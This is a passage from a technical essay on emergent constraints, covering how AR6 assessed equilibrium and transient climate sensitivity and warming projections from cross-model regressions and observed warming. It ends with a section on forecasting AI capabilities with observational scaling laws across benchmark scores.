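Peter Cox's constraint infers sensitivity from year-to-year fluctuations in global temperature. It meets AR6's own definition of a global constraint and has a theory behind it. Forster and colleagues nevertheless left it out, after discussing it at greater length than most of the studies they included.

Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, had analysed 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre. They took each model's annual global temperatures from 1880 to 2016 and moved a 55-year window along the series. Within each window they removed the linear trend and calculated Ψ, the measure that combines the size and the persistence of the remaining fluctuations. Models with a larger average Ψ had a higher ECS. Using the same data, Williamson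 and Sansom obtained the line

ECS = 1.23 + 12.06Ψ

with a scatter of 0.59 °C. The observed value of Ψ is 0.13 ± 0.016, which gives a sensitivity of 2.8 °C. The measurement error contributes 12.06 × 0.016, or 0.19 °C, and combining this with the scatter gives a standard deviation of 0.62 °C. This reproduces the published 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. On these figures, the chance of a sensitivity above 4 °C is less than one in 40.

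The slope is the most impressive part. Cox and colleagues predicted a slope of 12.2 from the theory and the models' average forcing and noise, and the fitted slope was 12.1. Few emergent constraints come with a numerical prediction of this kind. But the match is less independent than it appears. After trying several window widths, the researchers chose 55 years because it gave the narrowest range for ECS, and the slope agreed closely with the theory at that width. The best estimate of ECS, however, changed little with window width.

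Critics pointed out that the theory describes spontaneous fluctuations, whereas volcanoes, pollution and greenhouse gases have affected global temperature since 1880. Subtracting a straight line from each window does not completely remove their effects. Using another defensible method to separate the fluctuations from the trend, using different input data, or leaving out the strongly forced years after 1962 can put the median anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 °C.

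One group of critics calibrated the relation on simulations without external forcing. Forster and colleagues rejected that approach and sided with Cox. The observed record still contains forced fluctuations, so comparing it with unforced simulations makes the real climate look too variable and therefore too sensitive. The test can't be freed from the effects of forcing, because nobody can remove them from the observed record.

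The constraint also depends on the ensemble. With CMIP6 models in place of CMIP5, Schlund and colleagues got 3.7 °C, with a range of 2.6 to 4.8 °C. The estimates from post-1970s warming moved only from 2.8 to 2.6 °C between the two ensembles. Forster and colleagues considered the treatment of the ocean a more serious problem. Cox and colleagues had acknowledged that a single heat capacity represents the ocean poorly over long periods, and later work showed that including the deep ocean makes the upper limit on ECS less certain. A constraint that cannot reliably exclude high sensitivities is of little use where evidence is most needed. The IPCC team concluded that the method did not contradict the other evidence but was too limited to use directly. In *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (2024), Williamson, Cox and colleagues, who devised the relation, returned to the open question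 of why it appeared in one ensemble and not the next.

This decision was sensible, but it shows that the two classes were not a strict rule. The study by Dessler and Forster, which was admitted, also relies on short-term fluctuations, and Forster and colleagues saw major challenges in relating such fluctuations to the long-term response of clouds. They gave no explicit standard for admitting that study but not Cox's.

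### Ice ages and the Pliocene

Constraints from ancient climates avoid several of these difficulties. Researchers run a set of models under the conditions of a past period and fit a line relating each model's temperature change to its ECS. They then use that line to infer the real ECS from geological evidence of the temperature change that occurred. The climate was close to equilibrium in these periods, so researchers do not need to estimate how much warming is still to come, and the temperature change includes all the feedbacks. However, the temperatures come from indirect evidence, such as the chemistry of fossil shells, and few modelling groups run these simulations.

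Small ensembles produced contradictory results. In 2012 Hargreaves and colleagues found a usable relation between ECS and the cooling of tropical seas in the last ice age. In 2015 Peter Hopcroft and Paul Valdes repeated the study with a different ensemble and found that the relation was not robust.

Renoult and colleagues responded by combining ensembles from three generations of ice-age simulations and two sets of simulations of the mid-Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago when CO2 was close to modern levels. They tried several statistical methods, and for each period separately, the 95th percentile of ECS was below 6 °C with all of them. Combining the periods lowered it to 4.0 °C, with a best estimate of 2.5 °C.

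Agreement between estimates from a cold period and a warm one is stronger evidence than agreement between two estimates from the same period. If the geological evidence made both periods look warmer than they were, the ice-age cooling would appear too small and the Pliocene warming too large. The ice-age estimate of sensitivity would then be too low and the Pliocene estimate too high, so the error would make the two diverge. Forster and colleagues also took the agreement to suggest that the models represent reasonably well how feedbacks can change in strength as the planet warms.

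Even so, the combined study has the widest 90% range in the table, and its lower end of 0.8 °C is well below what the other lines of evidence support. Data from ancient climates make a very high sensitivity look unlikely but do little to constrain the lower end.

### From about 4 °C to 5 °C

Three of the seven studies put the 95th percentile at 4 °C or below. If the IPCC team had treated all seven as independent and multiplied their distributions together, approximating each by a bell curve in ECS, the result would have been 2.7 °C with a narrow 90% range of about 2.2 to 3.2 °C. Using only four studies with different observations (Pinatubo, the monthly energy budget, the newer estimate from post-1970s warming, and Renoult's combined estimate) still gives 1.9 to 3.3 °C.

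Forster and colleagues considered and rejected this option because several constraints reuse the same climate models, so their errors are probably related. They also judged the method immature, because researchers might not have accounted for all the systematic biases.

Williamson and colleagues describe a bias that the published error bars could not include. Two models can respond almost identically to moderate warming and then diverge once part of the climate system passes a tipping point, so a relation that fits well for moderate warming may fail for stronger warming. Parts of the real climate have tipped before, mostly with regional effects, but models disagree about where and when tipping would happen again.

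Williamson and Sansom give a deeper reason against multiplying constraints. Every standard emergent constraint assumes that once researchers know its predictor, they have no further reason to expect sensitivity to differ between models, or between the models and the real climate. Constraints based on temperature fluctuations and on clouds make this assumption about different predictors. Their probability distributions therefore rest on incompatible assumptions and cannot serve as separate measurements of sensitivity without a larger model that includes all the predictors.

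The IPCC team instead added uncertainty, without giving a formula, and assessed a 90% range of 1.5 to 5.0 °C with medium confidence. Nearly all the studies already put the lower end there, so almost all of the extra width is at the upper end. Forster and colleagues supported 5 °C by noting that no study in either class had a 95th percentile above it. This is doubtful for Dessler and Forster, whose published range covers only 66%. If the upper half of their distribution resembles a bell curve, the 95th percentile is about 5.4 °C. The Pinatubo study is also ambiguous, because the chapter labels its range of 1.7 to 4.1 °C as 90% in the table but as "likely", meaning 66%, in the text.

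Williamson and Sansom offer a more explicit way to add uncertainty. Researchers state how confident they are that the relation across models also exists in reality. That confidence determines how far the slope and scatter for the real climate might differ from those in the ensemble. At 90% confidence, for example, they allow a 5% chance that the real slope has the opposite sign. Applied to Cox's constraint, the method gives these ranges:

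| Confidence that the relation is real | 66% range of ECS (°C) | 90% range of ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.2–3.4 | 1.6–4.0 |
| 90% | 2.1–3.5 | 1.4–4.3 |
| 66% | 1.8–3.8 | 0.8–4.8 |
| 50% | 1.6–4.1 | 0.3–5.3 |

If we start from a constraint like Cox's, AR6's upper end of 5.0 °C would require a confidence between 50% and 66%, and its lower end of 1.5 °C would require more than 90%. This uneven discount is reasonable because the IPCC team suspected that several of its seven estimates were too low, and because a given error in λ has a much larger effect on high sensitivities. Moving the limit from 4 to 5 °C moves λ only from −0.98 to −0.79. Williamson and Sansom also warn against using their method on relations that researchers found by searching an ensemble without a physical argument. Lowering the stated confidence doesn't change the central estimate, so a spurious relation would still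 contribute its central estimate.

### How four lines became one range

Forster and colleagues summarised their evidence as follows. "Extremely likely" means a probability of at least 95%.

| Line of evidence | Central value (°C) | Likely (°C) | Very likely (°C) | Extremely likely (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 3.4 | 2.5–5.1 | 2.1–7.7 | – |
| Warming over the instrumental record | 2.5–3.5 | above 2.2 | above 1.8 | above 1.6 |
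| Ancient climates | 3.3–3.4 | below 4.5 | above 1.5 | below 8 |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 | – | 1.5–5.0 | – |
| Combined assessment | 3 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.0–5.0 | – |

A very likely range normally leaves a 5% chance above it and 5% below, while a one-sided limit puts all of the remaining probability on one side. The extremely likely limit of 8 °C from ancient climates is therefore comparable to the 7.7 °C at the top of the very likely range from process understanding. The third of the older lines of evidence has no upper limit, so emergent constraints supply the only one near 5 °C.

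The IPCC team determined the combined range with a qualitative principle rather than Bayes's rule. It noted that a formal calculation is possible but complicated, since someone has to choose priors and likelihoods. Under the principle, a value is improbable if one line of evidence gives it a low probability, even if another cannot exclude it. The value is more improbable still if two independent lines both give it a low probability. The combined range should therefore be close to the narrowest individual range, even when the lines partly depend on each other.

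In practice, this meant working to the nearest half degree. At the lower end, the process evidence gave 2.1 °C and the instrumental record also made low values unlikely, so the team chose 2.0 °C. It chose 5.0 °C for the upper end. All the lines of evidence supported the best estimate of 3 °C, or at least did not contradict it. This estimate corresponds to a λ of −1.3, slightly further from zero than the −1.16 from process understanding alone.

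The team set the likely range of 2.5 to 4.0 °C, the one most people quote, last. Some lines of evidence had no two-sided likely range, so the team placed each end about halfway between the best estimate of 3 °C and the corresponding end of the very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. For a bell curve, each end would be 58% of the way out, so halfway is a fair approximation at this precision. The likely range therefore adds no information beyond the best estimate and the very likely range, and any change to the upper limit of 5 °C would have affected it too.

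Forster and colleagues gave high confidence to the best estimate, the likely range and the lower end of the very likely range. They gave only medium confidence to the upper end, because they could not exclude a sensitivity above 5 °C.

### How much the constraints mattered

Forster and colleagues argued that the upper limit of 5 °C does not depend on emergent constraints, although the table seems to show that it does, because statistically combining the other lines of evidence also gives a 95th percentile close to 5 °C. They cited the WCRP review, whose Baseline excludes the constraints and has a 95th percentile of 4.7 °C for effective sensitivity. Adding the average difference of 6% between effective sensitivity and ECS gives an ECS of about 5.0 °C.

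A rough calculation with AR6's figures gives a similar answer. The process evidence has a λ of −1.16 ± 0.40. The central value and the 8 °C limit from ancient climates correspond to about −1.17 ± 0.41, and the central value and the 1.6 °C limit from the instrumental record to about −1.31 ± 0.70. If the three are independent, they combine to −1.19 ± 0.27, which puts the 95th percentile of ECS at about 5.2 °C. Adding the emergent constraints, already widened to 1.5–5.0 °C, would lower that percentile to between 4.4 and 4.8 °C, depending on how we fit a normal distribution to that asymmetric range.

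By this estimate, the IPCC team discounted the constraints twice. It widened their range, then did not use even that wider range to lower the upper limit below 5 °C. The second discount is easy to defend because the constraints overlap so much with the other evidence. Pinatubo, post-1970s warming and the energy budget all belong to the instrumental record, and the ice-age and Pliocene temperatures are also part of the evidence from ancient climates. Nearly everything new in the fourth line comes from the climate models that connect these observations to ECS.

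The constraints may have had more influence on the best estimate. In the rough calculation, the three other lines of evidence give a central value of 3.3 °C, close to the 3.25 °C boundary between rounding to 3.0 and rounding to 3.5. Adding the constraints lowers it to 3.1 to 3.2 °C, which rounds to 3.0. The calculation is too approximate to show whether the constraints changed the best estimate, and the IPCC team described its choice as a judgement about all the evidence.

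### Why the models' own sensitivities did not count

Up to the Third Assessment Report of 2001, the sensitivities of climate models were the IPCC's main evidence about ECS. AR6 was the first IPCC report not to use those sensitivities directly in assessing the range. Scientists still use the models throughout the other evidence, to estimate past forcings, turn scattered local temperatures from ancient climates into a global average, correct for the pattern effect and establish emergent constraints. Treating the models' sensitivities as separate evidence would therefore have counted the same information twice. Forster and colleagues suggest that the process evidence has effectively replaced these sensitivities, since it combines the feedbacks that models simulate well with other evidence for clouds.

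A collection of models is also a poor sample of possible climates, partly because the models share code. Modelling groups may also adjust or discard a version whose results look wrong before anyone outside sees it, and adjusting it can change its sensitivity, intentionally or not. Decades of development have not brought the models' ECS values closer together. The spread is larger in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, and the average is higher, partly because some groups corrected known errors in clouds that mix ice and liquid water. Simulating one type of cloud better can evidently make a model's overall sensitivity less plausible.

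Forster and colleagues compared individual models with observations rather than rejecting any because of their sensitivity. Both sensitive and insensitive models can match the warming since 1850, probably because strong cooling from pollution offsets high sensitivity in some models. Since 1975, when this offset matters less, models with an ECS above 5 °C have generally warmed more than Earth has. The few such models that simulated ancient climates also missed the observed temperatures. The one model with an ECS below 2 °C in that comparison also did poorly, falling outside the observed range or at its edge.

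These models remain useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes and for finding emergent constraints, which need a wide spread of sensitivities to reveal a relation. Much of a constraint's apparent strength can therefore come from models that few scientists believe, provided that the physics connecting the observation to ECS is the same in those models as in the real climate.

### Unknown unknowns

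Climate scientists sometimes call a quantity deeply uncertain, meaning that there may be errors they cannot foresee or express as a probability. Forster and colleagues accepted that each line of evidence might contain such errors. All the models could misrepresent a feedback, the pattern effect or the cooling from pollution could be larger than expected, and evidence from ancient climates is always indirect and incomplete. They widened the ranges of the individual lines to allow for these errors, but made no further allowance in the combined result. They argued that the lines were unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and that the result did not depend on any single one.

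The second argument is well supported for emergent constraints, since leaving them out hardly changes the upper limit. The first is weaker, because the same chapter warns that shared code could give the models common biases, and it relies on models in all four lines of evidence. A feedback missing from every model could therefore affect several lines at once. The observations behind those lines differ enough to make a large common error unlikely, but how unlikely is a matter of judgement, which is a good reason for the medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C.

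## The IPCC's transient response and warming projections: constraints from observed warming

AR6 discounted emergent constraints much less when assessing how fast the planet warms than when assessing how much it eventually warms. For the transient climate response (TCR), which describes warming while CO2 is still rising, Forster and colleagues used the constraints at close to their published uncertainty and gave them slightly more weight than the physics of individual feedbacks. A second AR6 team used observed warming to correct the projections of climate models, some of which warm too fast.

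### Three lines of evidence on TCR

Ancient climates drop out of this assessment, because they were close to equilibrium and TCR describes a climate that is not. That leaves three lines of evidence:

| Line of evidence | Central value (°C) | Likely, 66% (°C) | Very likely, 90% (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 2.0 | 1.6–2.7 | 1.3–3.1 |
| Warming over the instrumental record | 1.9 | 1.5–2.3 | 1.3–2.7 |
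| Emergent constraints | 1.7 | – | 1.1–2.3 |
| Combined assessment | 1.8 | 1.4–2.2 | 1.2–2.4 |

The IPCC gave process understanding the least weight because TCR depends on how quickly the ocean absorbs heat as well as on λ, and that rate had to come from climate models, as did the pattern effect. If the models underestimate how much ocean heat uptake and the pattern effect hold back warming, the true TCR is below 2.0 °C. The other two lines of evidence start from warming that happened while the ocean was absorbing heat, so the measurements already include the delay.

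Forster and colleagues did not publish their weights. A plain average of the three central values is 1.87 °C, which rounds to 1.9 °C, so the assessed 1.8 °C is weighted towards the two lower estimates. But those two estimates also have narrower ranges, and weighting each line of evidence by its precision gives 1.83 °C, so the difference in precision could explain the whole preference.

The ranges show the team's caution more clearly. Three independent bell curves with these widths would combine to a 90% range of about 1.4 to 2.2 °C. The team gave that range a probability of only 66%, because the instrumental record and the emergent constraints both rely on the same observed warming. Its 90% range is 1.2 °C wide, the same width as the range from emergent constraints alone. For ECS, the same team had argued that its upper limit would stand without emergent constraints.

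### From past warming to TCR

The method follows from the energy budget. While the planet is warming, the ocean absorbs heat roughly in proportion to the warming so far. If κ is the heat absorbed per degree, the imbalance ΔN equals κΔT, and the budget ΔN = ΔF + λΔT becomes

ΔT = ΔF/(κ − λ)

Setting ΔF to the energy trapped by doubled CO2 gives TCR. The same formula applies to the warming of recent decades, with the change in forcing over that period, ΔQ, in place of ΔF. Dividing one equation by the other removes both λ and κ:

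TCR = (ΔF/ΔQ) × observed warming

Under these assumptions, a researcher can estimate TCR from observed warming using the ratio of the two forcings, without knowing anything about clouds or the deep ocean. In practice, researchers estimate the ratio by fitting a line across an ensemble that relates each model's TCR to its warming over the period.

Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, list the necessary figures for 31 CMIP6 models. They measure warming from the average of 1975–1985 to the average of 2014–2024, which smooths out most of the variation from year to year. A least-squares line through their figures is approximately

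TCR = 0.61 + 1.46ΔT

with the models scattered around it by 0.30 °C. Their central estimate of 1.81 °C corresponds to an observed warming of about 0.82 °C on this line. The scatter alone gives a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.3 °C, and the published range is only slightly wider.

The formula has no constant term, but the fitted line has one of 0.61. Boardman and colleagues allow for a constant because the simple theory is incomplete and because random variations in each model's warming flatten a fitted line. A line through zero and the average of the models would give 1.74 °C, so including the constant makes little difference here.

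### Why the record starts in the 1970s

Pollution makes the earlier part of the record difficult to use, although a longer record would normally be better. Forster and colleagues put the total human forcing from 1750 to 2019 at 2.72 watts per square metre, with a 90% range of 1.96 to 3.48. Aerosols account for most of that uncertainty. Dividing AR6's forcing for doubled CO2, 3.93 watts per square metre, by the two ends of the range shows that each degree of warming over the whole period could indicate a TCR of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.0 °C.

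The trade-off between sensitivity and aerosol cooling also helps to explain why the models' warming since 1850 shows no correlation with their ECS.

Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s. Europe and North America then cut their emissions while other regions increased theirs, so the global total changed more slowly. Since then, most of the change in forcing has come from greenhouse gases, whose effect scientists know much better than that of aerosols. Femke Nijsse and colleagues also found that, after 1975, the change in forcing stands out much more clearly from its fluctuations.

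The period has weaknesses of its own. The surface of the North Atlantic swings between warmer and cooler phases over several decades, and its shift from cool to warm between 1970 and 2005 could have made the greenhouse response look too large. Over 1975–2019, however, the Atlantic and Pacific swings roughly cancel. Boardman and colleagues add that sulphur emissions have fallen since 1980, which has probably contributed to the recent acceleration in warming. If models underestimate how much the air has cleared, some of the resulting warming will be attributed to greenhouse gases and the constraint will overestimate TCR.

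The pattern effect pushes the other way. It matters less for TCR than for ECS because it influences both past warming and TCR, but it can still be serious. In the CMIP6 model GFDL-CM4, an energy-budget calculation on the simulated historical record gives a TCR of 1.3 °C, whereas the model's true TCR is 2.1 °C. Forster and colleagues attribute the gap to the pattern effect and to differences in how efficiently the ocean takes up heat. They did not correct the instrumental estimate of TCR for either, because there was too little evidence to do so.

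GFDL-CM4 is also among Boardman's 31 models. It warmed by 1.02 °C, and for that warming the fitted line gives a TCR of 2.10 °C, almost exactly the model's actual value. One model is weak evidence, but the example shows how a relation calibrated on recent decades can work where a calculation over the whole record fails.

### What earned the lighter discount

Three studies applied this method to TCR before AR6 appeared. Diego Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Thorsten Mauritsen introduced it, and Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues and Nijsse and colleagues tested it on newer models. Forster and colleagues give these results:

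| Study | Models | TCR (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen, 2019 | CMIP5 | 1.67 | 1.17–2.16 |
| Tokarska and colleagues, 2020 | CMIP6 | 1.60 | 0.90–2.27 |
| Nijsse and colleagues, 2020 | CMIP6 | 1.68 | 1.0–2.3 |

The lower ends of the three results average 1.0 °C and the upper ends average 2.2 °C, and AR6's range for the constraints is 1.1 to 2.3 °C. AR6 therefore added no visible margin for unknown errors. It didn't narrow the range either, although multiplying the three results together as independent evidence would have given about 1.3 to 2.0 °C.

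Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen, and Nijsse and colleagues, also estimated ECS from the same warming. The IPCC team added a margin to the ECS estimates but not to the TCR ones. Both used the same observations and models, so the reason for the different treatment must lie in the step from past warming to the quantity being estimated. TCR describes a climate that is still warming, as the real one has been since the 1970s. To estimate ECS, researchers must also assume that the models have the right ratio of short-term to long-term warming, which no one has measured.

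ECS is more sensitive to λ than TCR is. With ΔF at 4.0 and κ at 0.9, a λ of −1.33 gives an ECS of 3.0 °C and a TCR of 1.8 °C. Moving λ to −0.93 raises ECS to 4.3 °C but TCR only to 2.2 °C, because κ keeps the denominator well away from zero. An error common to all the models would therefore affect an estimate of TCR much less than an estimate of ECS.

Forster and colleagues gave only the link to observed transient warming as their reason for the extra weight, but the constraint had two other advantages that many of its competitors lacked. First, its mechanism is the energy budget, which predicts the relation before anyone looks at an ensemble. Second, it gave slightly lower values in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, even though CMIP6 models are more sensitive on average. An empty constraint returns roughly the average of the models, so its estimate would have risen. Peter Cox's constraint from temperature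 fluctuations also had a theory, but its estimate rose with the new models.

Repeating a study in this way tests the relation across the models, but not the observation. All three studies use the same few decades of warming, so if natural variability distorted that record, it distorted all three results. Mauritsen was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed his method, which raises a question of impartiality, though the two later studies are reassuring on that point.

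An earlier attempt shows why the ensemble matters. In 2012 Nathan Gillett and colleagues used a single model to separate the effects of different forcings on past temperatures, and got a TCR of 1.3 to 1.8 °C. When they repeated the analysis a year later with a set of models, the range widened to 0.9 to 2.3 °C. The first analysis had missed nearly two thirds of the uncertainty because all its results came from the same model.

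### How the projections combined models and observations

AR5 based its projections of global temperature mainly on the spread of the models. It took the range containing the middle 90% of them and called it only "likely", with a probability of 66%. For a bell curve, this is the same as multiplying the standard deviation by 1.7. The adjustment was easy to explain, but it left out the information in recent observations. AR5 then lowered its near-term projections by hand, which made them inconsistent with its long-term projections.

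For the first time in an IPCC report, *Future Global Climate* (2021), the AR6 chapter on projections, assessed future warming by explicitly combining model projections with observed warming and with the assessed ECS and TCR. The IPCC authors acknowledged that there was no universal, robust method for weighting models and that they still had to use judgement.

Half of the result came from CMIP6 projections that three groups had constrained with observations:

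- Yongxiao Liang and colleagues gave models more weight if they matched past temperatures well and did not merely duplicate other models.
- Tokarska and colleagues used the relation between recent and future warming, which is an emergent constraint in the strict sense.
- Aurélien Ribes and colleagues combined the models' simulations with the whole temperature record since 1850, using a statistical method called kriging.

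The IPCC team extended each method to every 20-year period between 2000 and 2100. For each period, it separately averaged the three methods' medians, 5th percentiles and 95th percentiles.

The other half came from an emulator, a very simple climate model that represents the ocean as two layers. The team drove it with AR6's estimates of forcing and chose its settings to reproduce the assessed ECS and TCR. With ΔF rounded to 4.0, the formulas λ = −ΔF/ECS and κ = ΔF/TCR − ΔF/ECS turn each pair of values into one pair of settings:

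| Setting | ECS (°C) | TCR (°C) | λ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 2 | 1.2 | −2.0 | 1.3 |
| Central | 3 | 1.8 | −1.3 | 0.9 |
| Upper end | 5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 0.9 |

Pairing the extremes like this is slightly cautious, because a climate with an ECS at the top of its range need not also have a TCR at the top of its own. Finally, the team averaged the emulator's percentiles with those of the constrained projections, giving each equal weight.

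Averaging percentiles is a much weaker way of combining evidence than multiplying probabilities. Averaging two ranges of equal width gives a range of the same width, while multiplying two bell curves of equal width gives one that is 29% narrower. The weaker method suits this case because the constrained projections and the emulator share evidence. The studies by Tokarska and Ribes influenced the projections, and also the emulator, because they were part of the evidence on TCR. Counting them twice moved the central estimate towards their results, but it didn't make the range look more precise than it was.

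### Models that warm too fast

The table shows how the procedure changed projected warming for 2081–2100, relative to 1995–2014. The last number in each scenario's name is the approximate forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. The first column of results gives the average of the CMIP6 models, and all bracketed ranges are 5–95%.

| Scenario | CMIP6 models alone (°C) | AR6 assessment (°C) |
|---|---|---|
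| SSP1-1.9 | 0.7 (0.2–1.5) | 0.6 (0.2–1.0) |
| SSP1-2.6 | 1.2 (0.6–2.0) | 0.9 (0.5–1.5) |
| SSP2-4.5 | 2.0 (1.4–3.0) | 1.8 (1.2–2.6) |
| SSP3-7.0 | 3.1 (2.2–4.7) | 2.8 (2.0–3.7) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.0 (2.7–5.7) | 3.5 (2.4–4.8) |

Most of the change is at the upper end. Under SSP3-7.0, for example, the top of the range falls by 1.0 °C and the bottom by 0.2 °C. AR5's convention, which lowered the confidence assigned to all the model ranges, would have made the ranges much wider. Applied to the CMIP6 models under SSP5-8.5, it would give a 90% range of very roughly 1.8 to 6.9 °C, compared with the 2.4 to 4.8 °C that AR6 reached using observations.

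The IPCC's assessment differs greatly from a simple count of models on questions that matter for policy. Under SSP1-2.6, 58% of the model simulations pass 2 °C above the 1850–1900 average at some point this century, but the IPCC judged that the real climate is unlikely to do so, meaning a chance of at most one in three. Under SSP1-1.9, 36% of the simulations pass 2 °C, but the IPCC put the chance at no more than 5%.

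Like the team behind the sensitivity chapter, this team did not declare the fast-warming models impossible, and Boardman's figures support this restraint. Six of the 31 models have a TCR above AR6's upper limit of 2.4 °C, and four of those warmed by at least 1.24 °C, which is 50% more than the real Earth. The other two have TCRs of 2.48 and 2.62 °C but warmed by only 0.84 and 0.96 °C. A model can therefore match recent warming quite well and still have a very high TCR.

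AR5 had selected models for its projections of Arctic sea ice by comparing them with observations. Dirk Notz later showed that natural variability had affected the comparison, so a model could pass or fail by chance. Shared code mattered less for global temperature. When researchers treated CMIP5 models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as a single model, the average and range of projected warming changed by much less than 0.1 °C. Nobody had done the same test for CMIP6.

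The team also checked its near-term range against forecasts for 2019 to 2028 from eight modelling groups, which had started their simulations from the observed state of the climate. The forecasts agreed with the assessed range. For 2021–2040, the assessed warming is 0.1 to 0.2 °C higher than AR5's, about the size of the reduction AR5 had made by hand. Even with the fast-warming models corrected, the central estimate for crossing 1.5 °C was the early 2030s in every scenario but the highest. That is about ten years earlier than the middle of the range in the IPCC's 2018 special report on that threshold.

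AR6 had no comparable constraint for other quantities. Some, such as September Arctic sea ice, scale closely with global temperature, so the narrower temperature range narrows their ranges too. Others do not, including rainfall over land and the strength of El Niño. For these, AR6 kept AR5's convention.

### The record years 2023 and 2024

AR6's constraints used temperatures up to 2019 at the latest. The two warmest years on record followed in 2023 and 2024, and 2024 was the first to exceed 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Some scientists asked whether the climate might be more sensitive than AR6 had concluded. Boardman and colleagues, including Peter Cox and Mark Williamson, repeated the constraint with the new data.

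| Estimate | TCR (°C) | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boardman and colleagues, data to 2019 | 1.76 | 1.43–2.09 | 1.21–2.30 |
| Boardman and colleagues, data to 2024 | 1.81 | 1.49–2.12 | 1.28–2.33 |
| AR6 | 1.8 | 1.4–2.2 | 1.2–2.4 |

The record years raised the estimate by 0.05 °C, and the new 90% range lies entirely within AR6's. The increase was small partly because the method averages temperatures over 11 years, so an extra 0.3 °C in a single year raises the average by less than 0.03 °C and the estimate of TCR by about 0.04 °C. But shortening the window to five years, which gives 2023 and 2024 much more influence, did not change the result significantly.

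Revising the temperature data changed the estimate more than adding new years did. With data ending in 2019, Nijsse and colleagues found 1.68 °C, and Boardman and colleagues later found 1.76 °C. The estimates differ mainly because the newer version of a widely used British temperature record shows more warming since 2000 than the older version. Differences in the choice of simulations and years also contributed.

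Boardman and colleagues tested how much they might have underestimated natural variability. In the worst case among the models, the true variability was 2.7 times their estimate. Using that figure widened the 90% range only to 1.18–2.42 °C, almost exactly the same as AR6's range. Scatter among the models causes most of the uncertainty, so a few more years of observations can't narrow the range much.

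The projections also changed little. Under SSP2-4.5, which is close to current policies, Boardman and colleagues estimate 2.7 °C of warming by about 2090 relative to 1850–1900, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 3.5 °C. AR6 has the same central estimate and a range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C. Boardman and colleagues conclude that the record years do not justify raising the likely ranges, and that keeping warming below 2 °C is still possible, though difficult.

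Some researchers do not accept constraints of this kind. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 for an ECS of 4.5 °C, based on how much less sunlight the Earth now reflects. In 2024 Kyle Armour, another lead author of AR6's sensitivity chapter, and colleagues argued that the pattern effect has slowed global warming and biased estimates that rely on observed warming. Boardman and colleagues respond that most of this research concerns ECS, and that the size of the bias depends on which record of sea temperatures researchers use. If Armour and colleagues are right, adding more years of data will not correct the constraint until the pattern of ocean warming changes.

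## AI capability forecasts: regressions across models and a developer's capability index

People who forecast AI capabilities also fit relations across existing models. A scaling extrapolation relates capability to computing power, benchmark scores or time, and extends that relation beyond the models used to fit it. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. Some forecasts predict how a model will do on a hard task from its scores on easier ones. Others track the best models over time on a single scale. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a trend of that kind to help decide whether AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

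### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

Fitting a conventional scaling law is expensive because developers must train the same design at several sizes. They then plot each model's errors against the computation, or compute, used to train it. On logarithmic axes the points fall close to a straight line. Few groups can afford this, and most public model families come in only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other people had already trained. They gathered 77 base models (models trained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families, along with their scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.

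The scores overlap heavily. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The leading combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three for about 97%. The other two emphasise reasoning and programming. A few numbers can therefore stand in for a whole table of results, and Ruan and colleagues used them to predict E, the fraction of a harder task that a model gets wrong. With three components, the relation is

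ln(E/(1 − E)) = β₀ + β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + β₃P₃

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the model's component scores and the β values come from a fit across all the models. Within each family, the components also rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, C:

P = u log C + v

The values of u and v differ between families, because some developers get more capability out of the same compute, but researchers assume that the β values are the same for every family. This assumption lets them pool 21 families in one regression and include a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose compute is secret, because they need only its scores.

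The first equation describes an S-shaped curve. If, for illustration, one component is enough, β₀ is 3 and β₁ is −1, then a model with P = 1 solves 12% of the harder tasks, one with P = 3 solves 50%, and one with P = 5 solves 88%. The curve predicts this rise, which might look sudden to someone who had seen only the weakest models. But its steepness has to be estimated from those models, where the curve is nearly flat. If β₁ were −0.8, the model with P = 1 would solve 10% instead of 12%, a difference that is easy to miss, but the model with P = 5 would solve 73% instead of 88%.

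Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curve to weak models and predicting the results of stronger ones. Models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, were enough to predict several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly. Fits to weaker models also predicted the gains that larger models would get from reasoning step by step, or from answering several times and keeping the most common answer. Models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, completing tasks through a series of actions.

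Hiding GPT-4's score from the regression is still an easier test than forecasting it, because the researchers could see the score while designing the method. Ruan and colleagues addressed this by publishing their fitted curves in advance and committing to check them against future models. Few emergent constraints have been preregistered in this way.

Reasoning models, which began to appear in late 2024, differ from the 77 earlier models in that they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They use much more compute while answering, and developers train them more heavily by trial and error. Both changes can break the relation between training compute and capability, even if scores on easy tasks still predict scores on hard ones.

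### Capability or size

The first component may be large because bigger models tend to do better at everything, in which case an average of all the benchmarks may mostly be a measure of size. Kearns (2025) examined this possibility in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is psychology's term for whether a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure.

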